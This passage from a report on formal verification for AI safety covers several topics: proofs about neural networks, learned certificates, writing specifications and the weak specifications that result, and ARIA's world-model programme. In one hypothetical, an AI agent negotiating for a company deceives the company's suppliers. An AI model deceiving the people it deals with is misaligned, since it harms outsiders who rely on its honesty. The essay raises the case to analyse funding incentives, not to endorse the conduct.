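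The simplest proof runs the model on every possible list. This gives the exact accuracy, but lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, would take 64^4 (about 16.8 million) runs, and each extra position would multiply that by 64. A short proof can instead use crude bounds on the weights, but the accuracy it guarantees may be too low to be useful. The aim is a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the model's actual accuracy.

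An explanation of how the model works can help with this. Suppose the model attends most to the largest number and copies it. A verifier program can then check from the weights that larger numbers always attract more attention and that copying works, without running the model on every list. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form, in which the program takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. Gross and colleagues found that more understanding gave shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

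Gross and colleagues call the obstacle "compounding structureless errors". No explanation accounts for every number in a network. A proof has to use the worst case for each unexplained remainder, and these worst cases add up, much as interval slack does. This happened in single-layer transformers that lacked several standard components. Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that hold in typical cases, which would no longer be proofs in the usual sense.

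Later work has mostly treated compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations. *Evaluating Explanations*, which lists two follow-up papers, describes the method as valuable because a better explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof. This helps interpretability researchers, but it does not certify any deployed model.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) were able to work with larger models by proving less about them. They used versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. One property they proved is that a given part of the model keeps attending most to the same word when the numbers representing the input change slightly. They estimate that these changes are 3 to 7 percent of what it would take to turn one token (a word or part of a word) into another, so the theorem does not cover even a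 one-word change to the prompt.

For the larger version, Zhang and colleagues could certify 41 percent of cases, taking about 45 minutes for each, while a search for counterexamples left up to 91 percent possibly true. Beyond the first layer, the results also rely on an error estimate from random samples, enlarged by a safety factor. They found no counterexamples to these results, but a sampled error estimate is weaker than a proof.

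### Learned certificates

When a network controls a machine, it is often easier to look for a certificate than to trace everything the network might do over time. A certificate is a function V that gives each state of the machine a number. If V falls at every step until the machine reaches its resting state, the machine must settle there. Such a V is called a Lyapunov function, and one example is the energy of a pendulum with friction. As with the water tank, checking a single step from every state is enough to cover all later steps.

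When chance plays a part, V only has to fall on average, and it is then called a supermartingale. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, used a version for machines that must reach a target and avoid an unsafe region. It has four conditions:

- V is never negative;
- V is at most 1 in every starting state;
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is a number greater than 1;
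- outside the target, wherever V is at most λ, its expected value falls by at least some fixed amount at each step.

The machine can become unsafe only if V rises from 1 to λ, even though V tends to fall. If this happens with probability p, those cases alone contribute pλ to the average of V. The average cannot exceed its starting value of 1, so p is at most 1/λ. With λ = 20, the machine avoids the unsafe region with probability at least 95 percent. In those cases it also reaches the target, because V cannot be negative and so cannot keep falling forever. Žikelić and colleagues proved a tighter bound.

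They trained neural networks to act as the controller and as V, and verified that the conditions held. They tested the method on an agent that had to find its way through a set of nine rooms despite random disturbances. Learning the whole route at once did not work well enough, so they divided it into stages, each with its own controller and certificate. The guaranteed probabilities multiply, so five stages at 99 percent each would give about 95 percent overall.

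This method suits small controllers. The condition on V must hold in every state, and a grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 points in two dimensions but 10^12 in six. The drone controller in VNN-COMP has six. The method also requires known equations of motion. In the drone problem, a small network approximates those equations, so the theorem is about the approximation, not a real drone. A language model that talks to the public has no short list of state variables and no equations of motion.

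Companies have a use for learned certificates, though not for proofs about AI. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) trains small networks to serve as certificates, which form part of a proof about a chip design. Two of its authors worked at Amazon's cloud division. A solver checks each certificate, and any counterexample it finds goes back into training. On 194 standard problems, the prototype completed on average 11 percent more tasks than the leading commercial tool in the same time.

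### Proving the network or replacing it

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds called model weights "completely intractable to reason about". His first reason was that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle. His second was that a theorem that treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers describes a different network from the one that runs.

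The results from 2026 support the first reason. The second is a real problem but seems less decisive. Rounding can make a result depend on the order of operations. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10^20 + 1) − 10^20 gives 0, while (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 gives 1. The VNN-COMP organisers had to tighten their rules because of such effects, and acknowledge that borderline counterexamples can depend on the software that runs the network. But a verifier can include rounding in its bounds, as the French tool PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. This makes the bounds a little looser, which is a much smaller obstacle than the size of the network.

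Quinn Dougherty, who by 2025 was promoting formal methods for AI security, reached a similar conclusion. Dougherty had seen compact proofs as the last real chance to verify neural networks in time, but judged the result roughly negative. The computation the proofs required grew almost with the cube of the model's width, so doubling the width required nearly eight times as much, and this was for toy models doing a toy task. Dougherty now considers applying formal methods to the learned component a nonstarter and would rather verify the software around it.

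Tegmark and Omohundro propose deploying ordinary programs instead of neural networks. They argue that networks are special because of how they learn, not how they run. Training can improve a network through many small adjustments, which does not work for a Python program. But once training has found a good algorithm, a conventional program should be able to run it just as fast. To produce that program, either the AI writes what it knows as code, or a second AI extracts the algorithm from the first one's weights. They concede that the first route may require an AI as capable as a human, which may come too late.

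The case in *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) rests on a conjecture that more intelligent systems can put a larger share of their knowledge into code. People can write down a modest fraction of what they know, while cats can't write down any. Tegmark also reported that AI, given a specification by a person, could write both a program and its proof 82 percent of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean.

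Those figures will have risen since, but they measure how well AI writes code when someone has already specified what the code should do, which doesn't test the conjecture. Tegmark's example of an algorithm for flying a rocket to a space station suits this kind of specification, since success can be defined in physical terms. Nobody has a comparable specification for recognising a face or giving sensible advice. If a program could do these things only by storing billions of learned numbers, verifying it would be as hard as verifying the network.

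Hatfield-Dodds made a related objection, that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so developers would keep using networks for those tasks and someone would still have to deal with the risks. This objection seems stronger than Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal when applied to general-purpose AI. Their proposal is more convincing for narrow tasks with clear specifications, and it is the only approach to learned systems that benefits directly from commercial provers.

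### Who works on it, and why so few

Universities and public research bodies built nearly all the tools in the 2026 competition. Two companies, Safe Intelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computing, and American and German public agencies supported the research. None of the leading AI laboratories appears among the entrants, organisers or sponsors. The time limits totalled 147.5 hours per tool, so the final runs of all thirteen tools needed at most about 1,900 machine-hours.

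The clearest commercial interest comes from aviation. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, supplied networks that predict how long a component will last. Manufacturers need approval from aviation authorities before using machine learning in safety-critical functions, and proofs of robustness could help them get it. The largest of these networks has 262,000 parameters, and seven tools solved all 62 problems.

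Low spending on proofs about small networks like these looks at least partly like neglect. The methods work and have improved quickly, and modest funding could pay for missing pieces such as checkable proofs.

Intractability explains the lack of proofs about large language models better than neglect does. In the worst case, ten times as much computing lets a verifier branch on only three or four more neurons, because each one doubles the number of cases. Universities have nothing to sell, yet they too have mostly worked on small networks, which suggests that a lack of customers is not the main reason. There is also some neglect. Dougherty observed that researchers had not put anything like the required effort into adapting their methods to transformers, and one team cited by Ladner and colleagues began work on large GPT models only in 2026. A donor would do better to fund new ideas about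 the structure of networks than more computing or better proof search. Commercial investment has not made this work redundant, and the case against funding it does not depend on the existence of Harmonic and Axiom.

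## Specifications: who writes them and who pays

The companies that proved properties of software in 2026 took most of their specifications from existing sources, such as fuzz tests, older programs or published standards. Many safety requirements have no such source. For example, no test suite or standard defines what it means for an AI agent not to harm strangers. Premise 4 of the redundancy argument is that either companies will write the missing specifications in the course of business, or no amount of money will produce useful ones.

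### Four tasks

Getting a usable specification involves four tasks, which the water tank illustrates:

- elicitation, or finding out what people want: the owner wants a dry yard, and the users want clean water whenever they turn on a tap;
- formal writing: someone turns the owner's wish into "x ≤ 10 at every hour";
- validation, or checking that the formal text matches the intent: someone notices that a controller that never runs the pump would satisfy it;
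- maintenance: someone changes the 10 when the owner buys a taller tank.

A prover can start work as soon as a formal statement exists, whether or not anyone has done the elicitation or validation properly.

Elicitation is hard partly because people have not decided what they want. Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications* describes human requirements as often contradictory, unclear or unwritten, and argues that optimisation and logical deduction cannot resolve many of the difficulties. For example, if the tank's owner wants the pump to stop early but the users want a full tank, no theorem can settle how much risk of flooding to accept for a reliable supply. Brooker (2026), writing about AI agents that build software from specifications, also leaves such conflicts to people.

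Validation can fail even when each statement looks reasonable. Jackson (2018), in a talk on software design, gives the example of an Airbus A320 that overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993. The designers wanted the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, to be off exactly when the aircraft was in the air. Software cannot observe this directly, so the specification required them to be off exactly when the wheels were not turning. The two conditions agree as long as the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is on the ground. On the wet runway the wheels slid at first instead of turning, so the software kept the reversers off, as specified, while the aircraft was using up the runway.

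*What if the spec doesn't match the code?* describes two ways to keep a program and its specification consistent during maintenance. Engineers can generate the program from the specification, or write it separately and prove that it matches, as the seL4 team did. Either way, the specification needs far more detail, which according to the article is too expensive for most teams. AI provers should help most with maintenance, because they can redo the proof after each change, but people still have to decide whether a change in the program's behaviour was intended.

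### Systems that resist specification

Mike Dodds, who found that few of Galois's clients wanted proofs, also thinks that most software has no specification to prove. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, which began as part of the same 2024 talk, Dodds argues that the most useful specifications tend to share five marks:

- they are mathematically clean, so a fairly simple notation can express them;
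- they are easy to reason about, so people can study the specification instead of the system;
- they draw a clear boundary between the inside of the system and the outside;
- designers and users broadly agree that the system should match them;
- they change little when the system changes.

Compilers fit this description. A compiler translates a program into machine code, and nearly everyone agrees that the machine code should behave as the original program does. Microkernels such as seL4, cryptographic libraries and parsers fit too, and these are the best-known successes of formal verification. A web browser such as Chrome doesn't fit, because nobody has a formal statement of what it should do, and Dodds suspects that no precise and coherent one is possible. Dodds considers verification "not difficult, merely expensive" once a good specification exists.

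Most large systems have too many informal specifications, none of which agree. A client might offer Galois a two-slide presentation or a 7,000-page requirements document. When Galois found the system did something the document ruled out, the client might say that it didn't matter, or that the team had changed it six months earlier. When Dodds asked whether a formal specification should allow some behaviour, clients had often never thought about the situation.

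Galois spent several years formalising the PDF document format on SafeDocs, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, in close cooperation with the PDF Association, which maintains the standard. The resulting specification neither described what real PDF readers do nor defined what they should do, even though PDF looks like an easier case, with a well-maintained standard, a huge stock of examples and many programs that read it. One cause was commercial. Users who cannot open a file tend to blame the PDF reader, so every reader repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. Most files in a large collection could not be clearly classed as good or bad.

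Dodds predicted that AI would make proofs easy to produce, and that people would then quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." The prediction has held up fairly well, as AI provers have made the most progress where a specification already existed.

However, PDF is a poor guide to some safety problems. A PDF reader has to open malformed files from strangers, whereas the operator of an AI sandbox can define a narrow set of permitted network messages and reject everything else without anyone else's agreement. Dodds also acknowledges that compilers and microkernels became easy to specify only after half a century of work on specification methods. More such work could make other systems specifiable, which counts against the pessimistic half of premise 4.

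### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers have tested language models on verified programming since before the commercial boom, but the best-known scores are little evidence of how well models write specifications. In the 2025 vericoding benchmark, a model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 27 percent of the 7,141 in Lean, 44 percent of the 2,334 in Verus and 82 percent of the 3,029 in Dafny.

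Those scores are now out of date. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports tests on 423 of the Lean tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, by then only a mid-tier model, solved 24.6 percent under the original procedure, which gave a model five attempts without step-by-step reasoning or tools. When it was allowed to reason, search Mathlib and build on its earlier attempts, it solved 60.3 percent with ten model calls per task and 95.0 percent with fifty.

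The testers left out about 94 percent of the Lean collection because those specifications were translated automatically from documentation or informal Python code, or came in part from files gathered on GitHub. *AutoSpec* (2026) also warns that translation by language models may change a specification's meaning. In a small version of the situation that Dodds predicted, a model could solve nearly every task whose specification the testers trusted, but they excluded the others because they doubted the specifications.

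VerifyThisBench, also from 2025, comes closer to testing the whole job. The model gets a description in ordinary language and has to write the specification, the program and the proof. Leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, passed less than 4 percent of the tasks, and many of their answers did not even compile. Today's models would surely do better, but a higher score would be hard to interpret unless someone checked that each specification matched its description. Experts can write reference specifications for comparison, but this is slow and has limited such collections to a few hundred simple problems.

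VeriEquivBench, a set of 2,389 harder problems, replaces the expert's reference with an automatic check that the program and the specification are equivalent. This makes large-scale testing possible, but a program and a specification based on the same misunderstanding would pass.

Real engineering projects also require the model to work out what the requirements mean. *Specification Engineering*, a report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, includes a study by Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the defence company Lockheed. People and AI agents received the same task of exploring designs for adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The agents produced well-formed documents but lost track of context, fixed details too early and let mistakes in meaning spread from one document to the next. Castillo-Effen called the results "specifictions". The human designers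 drew on unstated knowledge of the problem and reworded the requirements repeatedly before formalising them.

### Weak specifications

A model that writes its own specification can make the proof easy by requiring very little. For example, if a sorting routine only has to produce output in ascending order, a program that always returns the empty list meets the specification, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. The table adds requirements one at a time for the input [2, 1, 2].

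| Requirement | An output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | [] |
| It also has as many elements as the input | [5, 6, 7] |
| It also contains only numbers from the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| It also contains each number as often as the input does | [1, 2, 2] only |

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. The sorting specification is strong only when it includes all four requirements.

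Their tool proves that a specification is strong by calling the program twice on the same input and having Dafny prove that the two outputs are equal. Dafny can use the specification in this proof but not the program's code, so the proof succeeds only if the specification determines the output. To prove that a specification is weak, the tool alters the program until it finds a version that still passes verification but gives a different output.

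One program in their collection counts the rungs that someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too long. If the ladder's only rung is 463 units up and no step may exceed 1 unit, the program answers 462. But its specification requires only that the answer be at least 0, so a program that always answers 0 also passes verification.

Silva and colleagues checked 3,910 verified pieces of code from two benchmarks. For VeriEquivBench, a language model was asked to write one strong and one weak specification of each problem. In files with a single piece of code, 70.2 percent of the specifications labelled strong were weak. In the other benchmark, people had labelled 185 AI-written specifications strong, but 19 were weak. Human reviewers are therefore more reliable, but about one in ten specifications they approve is still weak.

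Experts' specifications have similar faults. Silva and colleagues recount an earlier study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system, in which researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests. The system still passed verification because its specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. If the requests had been payments, a customer whose computer sent one twice could have paid twice.

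Some AI-written specifications check nothing. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, an article from March 2026, describes one that defines a file import as permitted if the policy allows unsigned files or the file has a signature. It then checks that an import is not permitted when the policy forbids unsigned files and the file has no signature. This follows from the definition, so the check would succeed however the real system behaved. According to the article, almost every AI-written specification has this kind of problem, although experts get better results from the same models. The article also predicted it might be obsolete by June. Models have improved since, but Google DeepMind still had a person approve the Signal specification that autumn.

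Many safety properties deliberately leave most behaviour open, so strength is the wrong test for them. The tank's rule x ≤ 10 is weak because many controllers satisfy it, and Anthropic's theorem that a library does not crash is weak for the same reason. Searching for altered programs that still pass is useful even so. DafnyCert, for example, tries replacing the whole program with default values, which for the tank could mean a controller that always sets u = 0. An engineer who saw this controller pass would realise that the specification ignores the users' need for water. But no change to the controller would reveal that the world model leaves out rain.

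### Intent formalization

Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, proposes a research programme around such checks in *Intent Formalization* (2026). Intent formalization means automatically translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. In Lahiri's example, a user who asks to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] may want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], without any number that appeared twice. A language model may choose one reading without telling the user. A single approved example is enough to distinguish the two, while more critical software may justify a full specification and a proof.

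The main difficulty is that only the user can judge whether a specification is right. Lahiri therefore recommends two measures of quality that tools can estimate from examples: soundness (whether the specification accepts correct behaviour) and completeness (whether it rejects incorrect behaviour).

Take a program that lists the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification that requires every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. For [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result [2, 3] passes, so the specification is sound on this example. To estimate completeness, replace the correct result with wrong ones:

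- [1, 2, 3] fails, because 1 is not in the second list;
- [2, 2, 3] fails, because 2 appears twice;
- [2] passes, although 3 is missing;
- [] passes, although both elements are missing.

The specification catches two of the four errors, so its completeness here is 50 percent. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but automatic testing showed that it was incomplete. If the specification also requires every shared element to appear in the result, it catches all four errors.

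These measures can be used before a program is finished, but they require examples that someone has judged correct. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, is designed to collect such examples without wasting the user's time. A language model writes several candidate programs, and TiCoder looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, then prompts the user to say whether a given output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent when they used TiCoder.

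Better specifications also help train models. *ATLAS* (2025) describes a pipeline that generated 2,700 verified Dafny programs with specifications. Training on them raised a small model's score on one benchmark from 15.8 to 65.8 percent. Weak specifications could spoil such data, so Auto-Verus, a system for Rust programs, filters its AI-written training examples for soundness and completeness. Companies that sell provers have a direct interest in this kind of quality control.

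The most ambitious system that Lahiri describes, 3DGen, translates the prose of internet standards into a formal language for data formats. A verified tool then turns the formal text into a parser, the part of a program that reads incoming data. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard network formats. This is further evidence that money spent on specifications is not wasted, though Dodds had already listed parsers among the systems that are easy to specify.

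Lahiri concedes that most of the evidence comes from small benchmark problems, and lists among the open challenges software that keeps changing and programs that do several things at once. Two other limits matter for safety. TiCoder's questions cover only cases in which the candidate programs disagree, so if every candidate ignores rain, the user gets no question about it. And if a system mainly affects people other than its user, the user may be the wrong judge of whether the specification is right.

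### What companies pay for

Companies already pay for parts of this work. Harmonic's Aristotle turns plain English into Lean theorems. Amazon's cloud division turns customers' written policies into formal rules that software can check. Its scientist Byron Cook discussed policy checks and future guardrails for AI agents in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*. Galois offers to translate unstructured documents and policies with AI. Intel's *From Reading Specs to Mining Them* describes an AI tool that looks for security gaps in written specifications, with a storage drive standard as the example.

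Making proofs easier to produce probably increases demand for specifications. Cryspen's *EIC Transition Project* tells teams that use coding agents that "The bottleneck is specification and review", as one would expect if proof and specification are complements. *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2026), an issue of Quinn Dougherty's newsletter, called 2026 the year investors pressed mathematics companies to move into program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. A later issue, *Apr May 2026 AI Security via Formal Methods* (2026), welcomed three new companies, Midspiral, Sequent and Sigil Logic.

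Companies also share the cost of specifications that none of them owns. Makers of storage drives, phones and browsers need their products to work together, so their engineers spend time on common standards. Most of these standards are written in prose. According to *Standard Principles*, writing tests alongside standards has greatly improved both the standards and the products that follow them. These tests provide some of the validation that a formal version would need.

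Public money still supports much of the work on making formal specifications easier to write. DARPA, which paid for SafeDocs, also funds a project at Collins Aerospace to help ordinary product engineers build verified systems with generative AI. Collins Aerospace (2026) lists the need to learn a language for specifying properties among the barriers to adoption. A European Union scheme funds Cryspen's project. Galois, which is developing a specification language that fits into everyday programming, says that earlier approaches gave developers "little incentive to create specifications". Commercial demand is growing but has not yet replaced public funding for specification work the way it has for proof search.

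### Requirements without a buyer

In commercial work, the customer usually decides what the specification covers. *How to solve secure program synthesis* calls security a social construct, since "secure" can mean whatever qualities people choose to enforce. A blockchain company's specification will rule out spending the same coin twice, because the company would bear much of the loss.

Suppose instead that a company uses an AI agent to negotiate with its suppliers. The company would pay for a specification that keeps the agent within its budget. The suppliers would want one that stops the agent from deceiving them, but they are not the developer's customers, and the company might profit from the deception. That specification would also be harder to write, because people disagree about what counts as deception in a negotiation.

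The market for specifications of acceptable risk to society is even weaker. A laboratory that funded the collective deliberation that Dalrymple and colleagues want would bear the whole cost, while its competitors could use the result for free. The result might also be a limit that the laboratory doesn't want.

Laws could create some of the missing demand by making developers pay for harm to outsiders. Someone would still have to work out what the rules should require, and companies with an interest in lenient rules are a poor choice.

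Commercial tools can help with this work even if companies don't do it themselves. A program that finds gaps in a bank's specification can also find them in the specification for an AI sandbox, so donors have little reason to pay for general-purpose tools that draft or test formal text. They have more reason to pay for finding out what people outside the market want and for applying the tools to those people's requirements. Dougherty suggests in a newsletter assuming by default that advances in program synthesis will not reach AI security, so that people who disagree will work to apply them there.

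### Who has funded elicitation and validation

Responding to Dodds's article at the end of 2025, Dougherty said that someone should fund an organisation devoted to elicitation and validation, and asked whether anyone was working on it.

Atlas Computing, a nonprofit founded in October 2023, had already begun. Its chief executive, Evan Miyazono (2024), reported in *Announcing Atlas Computing* that it had raised nearly $1 million for all its work, mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Protocol Labs. Harmonic has raised almost 300 times as much. In March 2025, *Atlas Computing updates* (Miyazono, 2025) reported a grant to build prototype tools for generating and validating specifications. Atlas hired Jason Gross, who had worked on compact proofs for neural networks, for the ten months of the grant. The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences lists an Atlas project with the same aim under its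 AI safety programme (Schmidt Sciences, *Evan Miyazono*).

The prototypes were to start with plain-language descriptions of cryptography. Cryptography is a sensible place to test a tool because its published standards make mistakes easier to recognise. But companies already pay for specifications in this field, so the grant will add most if the tools later work on other kinds of policy, as Miyazono hoped they would.

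By February 2026 Atlas had broadened its strategy. It planned to build new organisations around the most neglected obstacles to making society resilient to AI, and was still raising money to do so (Miyazono 2026, *Atlas Computing updates*). It was also helping with CSLib, a Lean library of undergraduate computer science, and with a project to formalise Amazon's library for arithmetic on large numbers. CSLib could give people who write specifications a shared set of definitions, though Dougherty doubted in a newsletter that most real software draws much on the undergraduate curriculum. The arithmetic project seems less neglected, since Amazon has good reason to pay for proofs about its own code.

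In May 2026 Atlas and Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a hackathon on secure program synthesis. *The Secure Program Synthesis Hackathon*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes one track for tools that extract formal specifications from documents, old code and requirements, and another for validation. The two organisations also opened a part-time fellowship with 14 mentors or research teams. *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis* fellowship gives much the same reason as Cryspen, that as code becomes easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and validation. The fellowship may ease a shortage of specialists, but a few months of part-time research is much less than the dedicated organisation Dougherty had called for.

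ARIA has committed far more money. It moved £18 million originally meant for fine-tuning AI models into tools for modelling and specification, according to its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*.

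## World models: what companies build and what a proof needs

ARIA wants its new tools to help people write world models as well as specifications. Companies also invest in what they call world models, and two startups raised more than $1.3 billion for them in 2026. If a proof could use these products, premise 4 of the redundancy argument would hold for world models, and donors could leave this part of a guarantee to companies.

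### What a proof needs

A world model needs four properties before it can support a guarantee:

- its variables have explicit meanings, so that a specification can refer to the water level and an inspector can measure it;
- it covers every effect that matters to the specification, if necessary by allowing more than can really happen, which is known as over-approximation;
- it can express uncertainty both as probabilities and as ranges whose probabilities nobody knows;
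- its parts compose, so that engineers can model a pump and a tank separately and still prove things about the two together.

The water tank shows the drawback of the middle two. Suppose the users draw exactly 1 unit every hour. The controller can then run the pump whenever x ≤ 8, because 8 + 3 − 1 = 10. If the engineers know only that the draw is between 0 and 2, this controller is unsafe, because the level can rise from 8 to 11 in an hour when nobody draws water. They have to lower the threshold to 7 and store less water. The controller must now be safe even if nobody draws water for a year, because the model allows that.

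The engineers can recover some of the lost storage by accepting a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose the users draw at least 1 unit in any hour with probability at least 99 percent, whatever happened in earlier hours. With the threshold back at 8, the tank gets through a day without overflowing with probability at least 0.99^24, or about 79 percent. If the engineers know only that the hourly probability is between 95 and 99 percent, they have to use 95, and the guarantee for the day falls to about 29 percent.

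Suppose a faulty valve lets in 0.2 units an hour and the model omits this leak. With the threshold at 7, the level can reach 10.2, and the proof no longer guarantees anything about this tank. One remedy is run-time monitoring, which Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* includes in ARIA's plans. A monitor compares each observation with what the model allows. If the level starts at 5 and the pump runs, the model allows a level between 6 and 8 an hour later, so a reading of 8.2 shows that the model is wrong. But if the users drew 1 unit in that hour, the reading is 7.2, which the model allows, and the leak goes unnoticed. The monitor can detect the leak only in an hour when the users draw less than 0.2 units. If the first such hour begins with the level at 7, the monitor detects the leak only as the tank overflows.

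Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models on a scale, as they do verifiers and specifications. The lowest level has no model, and the second has a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read. The next three levels have, in order, causal models that AI has learned and people can test, causal models that experts have fully audited, and models proven to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The top level needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

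### ARIA's common language

Engineers use different mathematical languages for different systems. A differential equation can describe how the water level in the tank changes continuously. A hybrid automaton adds the pump's two modes, on and off, with a different equation for each. A Markov process can describe users whose demand changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. If one repair crew serves ten tanks, a Petri net can show when a tank has to wait by representing the crew as a token that each repair takes and later releases.

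Real systems mix these features, and Ammann argues that choosing any one language would limit what ARIA's tools could model. The programme's theory strand therefore seeks a single mathematical basis in which people can express and combine all these features, along with both kinds of uncertainty. It draws on category theory, the mathematical study of how structures fit together. Ammann's most ambitious comparison is with Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis of SQL databases.

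*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025) develops part of the mathematics. It treats a pattern for connecting systems as its own mathematical object, which can be applied to many kinds of systems.

Composition matters because the number of combined states grows very quickly. Ten parts with 100 states each have 1,000 states if engineers check them separately, but 10^20 if they check them together. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, work with ARIA funding on the mathematics of checking parts separately. Each part has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs, and its proof has to establish two things:

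- if the part is in a safe state and its input satisfies the assumption, its next state is also safe;
- if the part is in a safe state, its output satisfies the guarantee.

Engineers can then connect the parts by proving only that the guarantees imply the assumptions. Suppose the tank feeds a water heater that is safe on the assumption that it receives at most 2 units an hour. If the tank's outlet is guaranteed to release no more than that, the pair is safe. If the owner later replaces the heater with one that is safe under the same assumption, only the new heater needs a proof.

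Capucci and Myers extend this reasoning to Lyapunov functions, the energy-like certificates that fall until a machine settles. When a machine receives inputs, its function may also rise, but only as far as the inputs push it. As an illustration, let V₁ be the function for one machine and V₂ the function for a second machine that it drives. Suppose their rates of change satisfy

V₁′ ≤ −V₁ + a and V₂′ ≤ −V₂ + ½V₁,

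where a is the size of any outside disturbance. Adding the two gives

(V₁ + V₂)′ ≤ −½V₁ − V₂ + a.

Once the disturbance stops, the sum falls and both machines settle. The proof works because V₁ falls fast enough to outweigh the first machine's push on the second. If the ½ were a 2, the sum might rise, and an engineer would have to find another combination, such as 4V₁ + V₂.

Control theorists already knew that stable systems of this kind remain stable when connected in sequence. Capucci and Myers add a framework for treating this case much like ordinary state machines and random processes. Their worked Lyapunov example connects two systems in sequence, and they leave practical tools for future work.

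### Models built so far

The models people have built with these methods are still small. Topos Institute's *CatColab* is software for building models together, often as diagrams, and its developers want anyone "from citizen to scientist" to be able to contribute. In *Why build a categorical model?*, Hosgood (2026) used this approach to rebuild a published model of the immune response to respiratory viruses. The original has six equations, for the virus, healthy cells, infected cells, B-cells, antibodies and interferons (proteins that hinder infection).

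In these equations, infected cells die, produce virus and produce interferon at rates proportional to their number. This could be a single process, in which dying cells release both, or three separate ones. The equations are the same either way, but a diagram has to show one or the other, so a biologist can object if the diagram is wrong. Hosgood's final diagram has thirteen processes, two of which still do not fit the format properly. *Compositional System Dynamics* (Li, Patterson and colleagues, 2025) provides similar foundations for stock-and-flow and causal-loop diagrams, which show how quantities in a system affect one another.

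HASH, a software company that leads another part of ARIA's programme, has built larger models. It uses an extended Petri net whose tokens carry data that can change continuously and at random. Its examples include a fleet of eight trucks, each with 19 items of data, and a chip factory with 16 processing chambers.

Another HASH example models a customer's tank of liquid nitrogen. Under one ordering rule, the supplier sends a refill each time the customer has used 8 units. But nitrogen also boils off, so the tank can run dry before the customer reaches 8, and then no refill ever comes. In the simplest version of the model, the tank holds a whole number of units, so software can list every reachable state and find this deadlock. If the level can be any real number, software can't list every state. HASH can still simulate these richer models and estimate how often a tank will run dry, but extending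 formal guarantees to them is an open research problem.

ARIA hopes to go much further. Ammann's list of possible applications includes water treatment, energy grids, vaccine supply, epidemics and climate. For scientific models, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. That would be useful to scientists but would not guarantee safety, because a consistent climate model can still be wrong about the climate.

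The mathematician John Baez, some of whose work the programme uses, wrote in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) that he had no idea how successful the programme would be. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (November 2025) reported that many teams had been designing formalisms for the £59 million programme. Myers was supposed to integrate them all, which would have been a huge job, but the director had recently changed the plan.

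Companies have little reason to pay for a general modelling language because, as with Mathlib, their competitors would benefit too.

### Generative world models

The products that companies call world models are instead generative world models, neural networks that have learned to predict or simulate scenes, often from video. World Labs' *Atlas*, which is unrelated to Atlas Computing, accepts text, images, video and 3D scenes, and can produce up to a minute of video while the user controls the camera. World Labs offers it for games, visual effects and simulations in which robots can practise. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates scenes that people and AI agents can explore.

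Investors have put large sums into world models. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised over $1 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Observatory Agent Phenomenology's *Recursive Simulations Daily* (2026), a news digest. That is almost twice as much as Harmonic and Axiom have raised in total. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes world models as the next frontier for researchers who share such doubts.

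Odyssey raised the other large round in June (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). Its backers include Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD (The Irish Times, 2026, *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*). Nvidia has also backed Reactor, which supplies the computing power and software to run world models. These models are increasingly used to train and control robots, according to Shao (2026) in *Nvidia backs startup Reactor as buzz grows for world models*.

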